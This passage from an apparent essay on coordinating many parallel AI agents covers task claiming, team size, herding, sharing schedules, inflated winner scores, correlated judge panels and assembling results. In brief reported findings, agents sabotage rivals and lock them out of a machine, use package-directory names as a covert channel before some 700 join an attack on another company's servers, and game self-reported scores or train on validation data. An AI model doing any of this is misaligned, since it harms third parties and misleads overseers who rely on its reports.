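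Real agents will do worse than the table shows, because they do not choose at random. If 50 of the 100 agents choose among the ten most attractive of the 400 tasks and the other 50 choose at random from the rest, they will cover about 57 tasks, and 43 agents will be wasted instead of 11.

### Claims and assignments

Agents have to check that a task is free and claim it in a single step, through a shared database or script, as in the Equational Theories Project. If they post claims in a separate note, another agent can choose the same task between the check and the claim, and this becomes more likely as the team grows. If each of 1,000 agents starts a new task about once an hour, and a minute passes between reading the list and posting a claim, about 17 other agents will choose a task within that minute. In a team of four, the same delay would rarely matter. The CORAL agents collided anyway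 because the delay that mattered was the time since they had last read the notes.

Claims on tasks should also expire. A volunteer who loses interest can hand a task back, but an agent that crashes cannot, so the task looks taken for the rest of the run. An overseer can prevent this by requiring agents to renew their claims at intervals and releasing any task whose claim lapses.

Agents should not have to compete for access either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. A queue that gives each agent a turn avoids this.

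Whether a lead should assign the tasks is less clear. Zhang and colleagues' results favour assignment, but they come from teams of three workers. A lead that takes ten seconds to write each assignment would need almost three hours to give 999 helpers one task each. In a large team, it seems better for the lead to assign areas, such as one milestone to each group, and let helpers claim the smaller tasks within them.

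Assigning agents to parts of a problem also limits the search to places the overseer has thought of. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, choosing their own targets and discussing them on a forum. They found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned fixed directories to search, found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. Roughly half of the flaws the free agents found were outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods were about equally efficient. The free agents found 12 of the assigned agents' 21 flaws and missed the other nine. In searches like this one, where nobody knows where the best finds are, it makes sense to assign some agents to search the obvious places and let the others choose their own targets.

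### When to shrink the team

The number of tasks that agents can start now is a better guide to team size than the amount of work left. Let *W* be the total work in agent-hours and *L* the length in hours of the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. A team of *M* agents needs at least *W*/*M* hours and at least *L* hours. If no agent sits idle while a task is ready, the team needs at most about *W*/*M* + *L* hours. With 2,000 agent-hours of work and a 20-hour chain, 100 agents would finish in 20 to 40 hours and 1,000 agents in 20 to 22. The extra 900 agents save about 18 hours at best and spend most of the run waiting.

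Proof sketches shorten the chain, because agents can prove a theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas it assumes. Experiments rarely allow this. If the second experiment depends on what the first one measures, no agent can start it early.

Nobody knows *W* or *L* in advance, and the Fermat agents' estimates show how far off a guess can be. But an overseer can count the ready tasks at regular intervals. If there are more ready tasks than agents, a larger team may help. If there are fewer, the spare agents can review finished work or make second attempts at the tasks most likely to fail. Otherwise the overseer should stop them, because agents can keep using tokens after progress ends, whereas volunteers drift away from a stalled Polymath project. In one CORAL run on a programming task, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. In 98% of the final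 1,500 sessions, the agents only declared the solution optimal or waited.

Zhang and colleagues gave teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers the same total number of tokens. When the task was to speed up a small program, all four teams reached almost the same result, but the largest took 15 hours instead of 98. On four larger programming projects, the best team size was three workers for one project, seven for two, and a single worker for the fourth. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact ranking may be due to chance, but the main benefit of a larger team seems to have been speed.

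Small teams of agents can also complete large projects. Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier effort at another organisation used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook in a week. The smaller team used newer models and formalized a different book, so the comparison does not show how much its better division of work contributed.

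### Problems that do not divide

Some problems are hard to divide because every part depends on a common design. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running older models edited the same files, made conflicting changes and abandoned most of those changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad. Giving agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. Assigning roles doesn't settle what the game should be like, and someone has to decide that before the work is split.

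An overseer can also create conflict by giving several agents incompatible instructions for the same code. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without mentioning the others. Agents from every model tested assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged the others' work, in some cases by locking them out of the machine. Most groups running the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce, but only after a conflict.

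Other problems cannot be divided yet, because nobody knows what the parts are. Adding agents to a proof that lacks its central idea helps no more than adding volunteers to a stalled Polymath project. It is better to have the agents attempt the whole problem separately until one of them produces an outline. An overseer can test whether a problem is ready to divide by trying to write down, before any work starts, what each part must deliver and how to check it. This is possible for Huang's lemmas but not for a goal like "make the game fun".

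Finally, many tasks are too small to be worth dividing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they need copies of the same background, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. As single agents improve, fewer tasks will be worth dividing. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in its title.

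## Deciding when agents should see one another's work

Agents always need to know which tasks others have claimed. It is harder to decide whether they should also see one another's results. Sharing results helps agents build on one another's work, but it risks herding. If an early result is misleading, every agent that reads it may follow it, leaving none to test the alternatives.

### How a group can settle on a wrong answer

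In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. In what economists now call an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices.

Suppose people choose in turn between two methods that seem equally good at first. Each person has private evidence, such as the result of a small test, that points to the better method 70% of the time. Each can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and flips a coin if the methods still seem equally good.

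The first person follows their own evidence. The second person makes the same choice if their evidence points the same way, and flips a coin if it points the other way, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out.

Suppose the first two people chose the same method, but the third person's evidence favours the other one. That evidence cancels out the first person's, leaving only the second person's choice to go on. The second person may have flipped a coin, but is more likely to have had evidence for the method they chose. That method is therefore still the better bet, by 57% to 43%, so the third person picks it too. Because the third person would have picked it whatever their evidence, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after. If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh.

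The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The 0.85 is the chance that the second person's evidence is right (0.7) plus the chance that it is wrong but the coin lands the right way (0.15). By the same reasoning, they are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise the process starts again, so the chance that the group ends up wrong is

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25.

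A large group is therefore wrong about 25% of the time, only slightly better than one person's 30%. If 101 people instead decide independently and take a majority vote, they are wrong about once in 77,000 tries. Copies of one model would do worse than those 101 people, even without seeing one another's choices, because their errors are correlated.

People can reduce the danger by sharing their evidence as well as their choices, so that those who come later can combine it, or by having the first few decide in private. A majority of 11 independent votes is wrong 8% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong only 3% of the time.

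### Does less communication help?

Sharing evidence doesn't remove the danger entirely, because what people believe affects which evidence they collect next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with simulated scientists who repeatedly tested whichever of two methods looked better and shared their data with connected colleagues. When everyone saw all the data, the group agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often than when the scientists formed a ring and saw only their neighbours' data. A few unlucky early results could persuade a fully connected group to drop the better method. Nobody then tested it again, so no new data could correct the mistake.

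Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a wider range of settings. They found that less communication helped only in a narrow range of them, where the problem was hard because there were few scientists, each test produced little data, and the methods were nearly equally good. In other settings, restricting communication mainly slowed the group down.

Studies of groups searching for a good design, rather than choosing between two methods, have also disagreed. In David Lazer and Allan Friedman's 2007 simulation, well-connected groups improved faster at first, but poorly connected groups eventually found better solutions to complex problems. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tried a comparable task with groups of 16 people, and the well-connected groups did better. This may be partly because people keep exploring when a simulated agent would copy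 its best neighbour. An overseer therefore can't assume that restricting communication will help, because that depends on how hard the problem is and how readily the agents copy one another.

### Two experiments on when to share

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested when contestants should share their work in a two-week TopCoder contest. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write software that annotates genomic sequences quickly and accurately. They randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of similar skill. In the first group, code stayed private until the end. In the second, each submission was immediately visible to the whole group. The third group began sharing code in the second week. Even in the private group, participants could see one another's scores.

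| | Shared at the end | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group that shared throughout produced the best program from less than a third as many submissions. It also explored less. By a standard measure of concentration, its submissions were as varied as an even spread across about seven approaches, compared with ten for the private group.

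Each sharing rule had only one trial, and Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher score under constant sharing is not a general result. The task allowed steady improvement, and participants could tell at once from an automatic score which code was worth copying. If good approaches look unpromising at first, a narrower search could do much more harm.

People who shared throughout also worked less, reporting an average of 10 hours instead of 14. Their group's rules gave half the prize money to people whose code others had reused, which reduced the reward for a winning program. Sharing should reduce agents' effort less, since they don't work for prizes.

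In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer tested occasional sharing as a compromise between constant sharing and none. Groups of three people had 17 rounds to find the shortest route they could through 25 cities on a map. Some saw their partners' routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

The groups that shared every third round found the best possible route in 48.3% of trials, against 33.3% for those that shared constantly and 44.1% for those that never shared. The lead over groups that never shared could be due to chance. But the groups that shared every third round also had better average routes than those that never shared, and their averages were about as good as those of groups that shared constantly. Even the person with the best route tended to improve most in the rounds when sharing resumed. After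 two rounds apart, the partners' worse routes still contained correct sections that the best route lacked.

A second set of trials makes it less likely that this result carries over to agents. In these trials, participants could reload their own best route with one click. They tried 20–29% fewer distinct routes, and all three sharing rules led to the best route in 38–39% of trials. Agents usually save their best version in a file or repository, so they are more like these participants than the ones who benefited from breaks.

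### How readily agents follow one another

Agents seem more prone to herding than people, at least on simple choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs after seeing how often others had done so. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents saw nothing about other agents, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents with songs in random order and eight with the most recommended songs at the top.

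The recommendation counts shifted agents' choices away from their independent ones by much more than in the human experiment. On the researchers' measure, the average shift was nine times as large when the list was in random order and four times as large when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

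People eventually recovered from bad starts. In 15 of 16 human populations, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier downloads did. The agents' choices showed no consistent improvement.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first in the list. The size of the gap between agents and people is uncertain, because the songs had no correct ranking and the agents read lyrics whereas the people had listened to music. Still, ranking results by how many agents have adopted them seems a bad idea.

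### When sharing makes agents more productive

Sharing can also help agents a great deal. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared agents that exchanged results with the same number of agents working alone. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games in which the player has to work out the rules. They ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer models solve these games easily and would have left little room for improvement.

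Averaged over all 25 games, teams of five agents that shared results completed a game 8.0% of the time. When five agents worked separately, at least one succeeded 2.2% of the time, and it would have taken 33 separate agents to match the team. The gain came from only four games. In one of them, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Teams used about twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but 33 separate agents would have used almost five times as many as a team.

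Sharing helps because agents can build on one another's partial progress. When agents share, the first to solve a stage moves everyone on to the next, whereas separate agents succeed only if one of them gets through every stage by itself. Suppose a problem needs ten improvements in a row, each of which takes one agent an hour on average. Park and colleagues use a simple model in which a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment and copying takes no time. Under that model, five agents that share need two hours on average, while the fastest of five separate agents needs about 6.6.

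Herding reduces this gain. If the five agents explore only two different directions, they need five hours. If they all do the same thing, they need ten, which is slower than not sharing. If the problem takes a single leap, sharing saves no time even when nobody herds.

A longer task shows how agents can share without all doing the same work. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. One found a compact design, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then worked on different parts of it. The first agent's own variation later fell slightly behind, but the agent kept it and combined it with another agent's improvement. The final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best program from agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The team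 result comes from a single run.

Two conditions seem to matter for whether sharing helps. Each agent needs enough resources to explore, because reading and writing messages takes time. In two of the games, five agents splitting one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent. Agents also need a way to tell whether a shared result is an improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks whose full tests run only after the agents finish, pairs that shared their work solved 60.7% of tasks. When two agents worked separately, 62.4% of tasks were solved by at least one of them. Sharing brought no visible benefit, though there were too few trials to tell whether it did any harm.

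Results from other research tasks are mixed. *AutoScientists* reports that six agents trying to improve a small language model lowered its error score from 0.998 to 0.9833 without sharing, while the full system lowered it to 0.9777. The isolated agents ran fewer experiments, 50 against 71, which may explain part of the gap. Their improvements also did not fit together. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), shared knowledge sped up the search and helped the weaker agents catch up.

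Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from sharing work in *The Weight of Teamwork*. Their agents looked for formulas that fit a set of measurements, with 50 calls to a small model for each problem. Splitting the calls among ten separate agents instead of giving them all to one cut the average error about fivefold, although the error on a typical problem fell much less. When five agents in a ring each read their neighbour's latest answer, the average error was about twice that of five separate agents. Letting all five read one another's answers made no clear difference.

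The ring did badly here, although it did well in Zollman's simulations. The two are not quite comparable, because Zollman's scientists passed on data and these agents passed on proposed formulas and arguments for them. The agents in the ring also took turns, as people do in a cascade. On 72 of the 100 problems, at least 80% of the group's answers had the same form, which never happened with separate agents.

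Giving agents a communication channel doesn't guarantee they will use it well. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave a message board to agents based on 13 models, without telling them to use it. Only three of the models improved their scores meaningfully.

### Station and the private start

This leaves open whether agents should work privately before they start sharing. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community of six agents based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Time passes in ticks, and each agent gets one turn per tick. A new agent spends its first 20 ticks alone, with access only to the records of its own predecessors. After that it can read other agents' papers, post on a forum and send mail.

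Agents choose their own research directions, but a supervisor agent makes them keep each one for at least 60 ticks. Every 50 ticks, the agents must also review their work as an outside expert would. In one version of the review, they consider whether they are just following others.

Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three published AI papers and withheld the answers. Station recovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings, compared with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which a lead agent directs the others. Removing both the supervisor and the reviews cut Station's result on one paper from 76% to 58%. This suggests that agents that can see one another's work benefit from committing to a direction, although the test can't separate the effect of the supervisor from that of the reviews.

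The comparison provides little evidence about whether agents should start by working privately, because both systems did. Du and Chung adapted instructions that OpenAI had published for a mathematical proof. They told the Codex lead agent to keep early exploration independent, withhold its favourite hypothesis from the other agents, and share findings only after the agents had recorded them. This advice is sensible, but the Codex system recovered far fewer findings than the other system. The two systems also differed in their models and working methods, and Du and Chung did not test the timing of sharing separately.

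### A sharing schedule

The first decision is whether agents should share results during the run. They probably should if they can measure their own progress and build a solution in steps. If they can't, or if each has only a small budget, it is safer to keep them separate and compare their results at the end. This advice is based on evidence from AI agents, mainly Park and colleagues' experiments.

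When sharing looks worthwhile, each agent should begin by declaring an approach that no other agent has claimed. It should then work without seeing others' results until it has recorded a first result of its own. In Station, this private period lasts for 20 of the 150 ticks an agent can live, or about 13%, which would be roughly six hours of a 48-hour run. The cascade model and the experiments with people support having a private period. It should be short, because Park and colleagues' teams did well with open communication from the start, though they also had to declare distinct approaches.

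An instruction to work alone may not be enough to keep agents apart. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate* recounts an incident in which agents found that they could create directories in a store of software packages and that other agents could see the names. They used the names to send each other messages, and about 700 agents later took part in an attack on another company's servers. To keep agents separate, the overseer has to give them separate machines and storage.

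After the private period, agents should post measured results, the evidence behind them and instructions for reproducing them. They should also post failures, since another agent may be able to make the idea work. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, an agent proposed a better rule for packing shapes into a rectangle, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A teammate rebuilt the rule from the first agent's message alone, which led to a record. Agents should not see how many others have adopted each result, because Hashemi and colleagues found that such counts encourage herding. Giving agents an example of an ideal report can also narrow their work, because they tend to imitate it.

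Park and colleagues told agents to adopt another agent's approach only when its measured result was clearly better, and to keep at least one meaningful variation of their own. Both rules seem worth copying, although nobody has tested them separately. It also makes sense to keep a few agents isolated for the whole run, both to protect against a shared mistake and to let the overseer compare their progress with that of the agents that share work.

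Exchanging results every few hours may be better than sharing constantly, but the evidence comes from studies of people, and the benefit disappeared when they could save their best work. An overseer could try to restore it by having some agents start afresh after each exchange instead of continuing from their best version. Agents should still see immediately which tasks others have claimed. They should also see any lemma as soon as a proof assistant has checked it, because they may be waiting for it and it is unlikely to mislead them.

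The overseer should count the distinct approaches before and after each exchange. If most agents have moved to one approach and the score has stopped improving, the overseer should assign some of them to the abandoned ones. This is possible only if earlier work survives, so the shared record should keep every candidate. Keeping them all also matters for the final choice. When Shi and colleagues chose the best formula from the whole run, agents that read all the other agents' answers did about as well as agents that worked separately. When they chose only from the last round, the sharing agents' average error was more than five times that of the separate agents.

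## Combining many results into one conclusion

When a parallel run ends, the overseer has many results and usually needs one conclusion. The overseer can pick the best result (as the sponsor of an innovation contest does), pool several answers to the same question, or assemble results that each cover part of a larger problem. All three methods can go wrong without visible signs. A winner's score includes luck, pooled answers may agree only because the agents share a mistake, and assembled parts can each be correct but not fit together.

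### Why the winner's score is too high

The entry that scores highest on an imperfect test is probably good, but it was probably lucky too. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the entries' true quality and *e* the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. If both follow normal distributions, the best of *N* scores should exceed the average by

*m*<sub>*N*</sub> × √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *m*<sub>*N*</sub> is again the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, only a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real. Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of the parents' advantage the offspring will inherit.

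With 1,000 entries and measurement noise as large as the spread in true quality, the winner scores about 4.6 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is about 2.3 above. The table compares this with results for fewer entries and for more thorough testing. All figures are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Entries | Tests per entry | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
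|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Testing 100 entries ten times each takes as many tests as testing 1,000 entries once, but it finds a slightly better winner, gives a far more accurate score, and requires 900 fewer entries. An overseer who already has 1,000 entries can test them all once and use the remaining tests on the entries that scored highest.

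The problem gets worse when the agents are alike, because similar attempts differ less in quality while the noise stays the same. If the spread in true quality is half as large as the noise, the top-scoring entry out of 1,000 scores 3.6 noise standard deviations above average, but only 0.7 of those 3.6 standard deviations reflect better quality.

### What leaderboards showed

In many contests, people can submit again after seeing their score, so they can fit their entry to the test. A contestant could submit random answers, note which submissions happened to score well, and combine those into an entry that scores well on the test but would do no better than chance on new data. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, guards against this by using one part of the test data for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other part for the final ranking.

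Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if the entry beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Contestants therefore learn nothing from small lucky gains. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it could be ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100. Blum and Hardt's bound on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter over the same range.

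In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in over a hundred Kaggle contests. They found little overfitting, much less than the worst case allows, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or badly split data. For contests scored on accuracy, the researchers suggested a test set of at least 10,000 examples.

Bertran, Roth and Wu studied the same question with AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Agents based on Claude Opus developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, some over several hundred rounds. They could see their models' scores on a validation set but not the data in it. On all eight tasks, the models' scores on new data stayed close to their validation scores. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether a new model beat the previous best, so an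 overseer can hide the exact scores with little loss in performance.

The result changed when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points the researchers checked, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Some agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

Much smaller test sets can mislead even without such instructions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. With 16 questions, it reported a gain of 18.8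 points at classifying bank customers' queries, but the real gain was about 1.2 points.

The size of the test sets explains much of the difference between the two studies. If a system is right 75% of the time, its score on 16 questions has a standard error of about 11 points. On 5,000 examples, the smallest validation set Bertran and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.6 points. Research agents are often closer to the small case, because an experiment that takes hours to run may be repeated only a few times.

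### Retesting the winner

The remedy is to retest the winner on data not used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, using about a tenth of the resources the search took. A single estimate was still off by about six points, so confirming a gain of two or three points would take several hundred questions.

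Retesting corrects the reported gain but doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Hu and Tang chose a rewrite using half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. An overseer who retests ten finalists and picks the best is also likely to overstate the gain again, though by less, and needs another unused test set for the final figure.

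The agents should not run the final test. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents sometimes gamed self-reported scores, and that lucky splits of the data let inferior solutions win. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents' feedback included the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the feedback, set aside about 40% of the recordings and scored the final solutions on those recordings without the agents' involvement.

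Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect a winner with an inflated score. They had an agent summarise the winning method in at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and gave the summary to a fresh agent with the training data but no access to the validation set. If the method was sound, the fresh agent could usually match the score. They flagged a result when it could not, which caught all 38 inflated results and wrongly flagged only six of the other 64. This works for machine learning because a capable agent already knows the standard techniques. It would be less informative for a result that depends on a long and unusual construction.

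### How many votes a panel is worth

When no test can score the results, an overseer may ask several agents for a verdict and take the majority. The panel's value then depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine models from seven developers were together worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the limit was about 2.3 votes.

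The majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, whereas a majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. An overseer can rely on the best judge only after identifying it, and testing the judges on a few dozen questions with known answers may help more than adding judges.

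Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Using only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard questions.

Even a unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Disagreement was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the panel split. A person with little time should therefore read the split decisions first, along with a sample of the unanimous ones.

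People's errors are also correlated, but human panels were about twice as independent, with every ten people equivalent to four to six independent votes. This estimate is rough because it treats people as interchangeable and the sentence pairs were often ambiguous.

Correlated votes also make statistics look more precise than they are. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, there are 1,000 votes but still only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues calculated that treating their judges' votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so the margin of error should be about 70% wider. It is safer to combine the votes on each pair first and count each pair once.

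### When many teams analyse the same data

Agents working on a research question often each analyse the data and report an estimate, since such questions rarely have a simple yes-or-no answer to vote on. The overseer then has to decide what the estimates show together. Social scientists and neuroscientists have studied what happens when many people analyse the same data and report their results.

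In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later reanalysis of the study's data found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with the analyses they chose and the conclusions they reported.

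In a brain-imaging study, 70 teams received scans of 108 people and answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and their choices affected the results, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. The 70 analyses aren't independent studies, because they all used scans of the same people. Averaging them can reduce the influence of one team's odd choices, but it can't remove an error that comes from the sample of people.

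Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration study had tested several hypotheses. The data contained several measures of immigration and six of support for policies on subjects as different as pensions, housing and jobs. Immigration could reduce support for one policy but not another, so teams that disagreed could all be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had set out to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. A loosely worded question is therefore realistic, but if an overseer's agents interpret it differently, the average of their results may not answer any of the questions they tested.

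### Agents whose estimates agree and whose verdicts don't

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent analysed the data from scratch in 20 separate runs, which the researchers compared with the work of 20 of the human teams. In each run, Codex did about as many analyses as a human team, and Claude Code did about three times as many. By the researchers' measures, Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' methods, and Claude Code's were more diverse.

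The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The agents varied less than people in their choice of countries. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and few runs of either agent included Eastern Europe. So many analyses can still leave an important alternative untested.

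The researchers then changed the instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy had no detectable effect on their estimates or verdicts. Telling them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis had a large effect on Claude Code's verdicts. Under neutral instructions, two of its 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with 18 under these instructions. Its estimates barely moved, with the share that were significantly negative rising from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three to five.

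Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 Claude Code runs included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being significantly negative. Under the new instructions only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule found support. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule also found support. Some of those rules were easy to satisfy, and only two of the 20 final reports quoted a rule from the plan. Asking an agent to write its own rule is therefore weak protection if its instructions also favour a conclusion.

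The experiment covered one question and two agents, and it used an unusually blunt instruction, which Claude Code roughly followed. In practice, an overseer who asks agents to "find evidence that" a method works may get 20 supportive reports and mistake their agreement for confirmation. The overseer would see the problem in the estimates behind the reports, but not by pooling the reports alone.

### Listing the choices instead of adding analysts

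An overseer could run more agents to try to cover more of the possible analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 150 Claude Code agents. Each received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and estimated the yearly trend in six quantities, such as trading volume and volatility. The design followed an earlier study of 164 teams of finance researchers.

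Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation between their estimates. Agents that used dollars found that volume rose by about 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both can be true, since the price of a share rose. Agents that made the same choice got nearly identical answers.

A vote would only have shown which measure the agents used more often. Sixty of the 150 Claude Code agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents in a follow-up test. A majority of the Claude Code agents would presumably have voted that volume rose, and a majority of the Codex agents that it fell.

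Adding agents also failed to bring in some approaches. All 150 agents estimated a trend with the same basic method, although 58% of the human teams used a different method, based on relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. If 2% of agents would choose a method, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 150 will use it, but a larger sample doesn't help if no agent would choose it.

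Discussion did not settle the differences either. After written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the overall spread stayed about the same. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80–99% among those that converged on the same kind of measure. Much of this was imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement after such an exchange therefore gives an overseer little evidence that any agent found the better analysis.

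Gao and Xiao instead list the choices first and then test them systematically. One agent reads a study's data and code and lists every decision an analyst could have made differently. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to calculate statistical significance before seeing any estimates. A third writes a program that runs the combinations of valid options for the most important decisions, usually 100 to 250 combinations. A fourth reviews the program, and results count only once this agent finds no serious faults.

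They applied this to ten published papers, running 1,755 analyses in total at a median cost of $56 a paper. The system reproduced the original estimates in every case, but the share of valid analyses that supported the published conclusion varied widely. For two papers it was zero. In another, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses with the original definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative definition, so readers can focus their debate on which definition is better.

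These percentages are not probabilities that a paper is right. Each analysis counts once, even if ten others are almost identical, and options the listing agent missed do not count at all. An agent also decided which options were valid, and a specialist might disagree. Having a second model and a person add to the list before any analysis runs would make gaps less likely.

### Assembling parts

When agents have each solved part of a problem, an error in one part can make the whole conclusion wrong. If a conclusion depends on 30 results and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 74%. Averaging doesn't help, because the other agents' answers can't make up for a missing or false step.

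Results can also be correct individually but incompatible. If one agent estimates trading volume in dollars and another estimates transaction costs per share, multiplying their results gives a meaningless number. The overseer can prevent this by setting definitions, units and assumptions before the agents start, and by having a program reject any result that does not use them.

Improvements to a design need to be tested together. Suppose ten agents each report a change that raises a score by two points, but half of each gain is luck from picking the best of several attempts. The reported gains add up to 20 points, but the combined changes would raise the score by only 10, even if they did not interfere with one another. They may also interfere, as in *AutoScientists*, where the improvements made by isolated agents did not combine. The overseer should score the combined version on unused data,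 then remove one change at a time to see which ones contribute.

### Rules for reaching a conclusion

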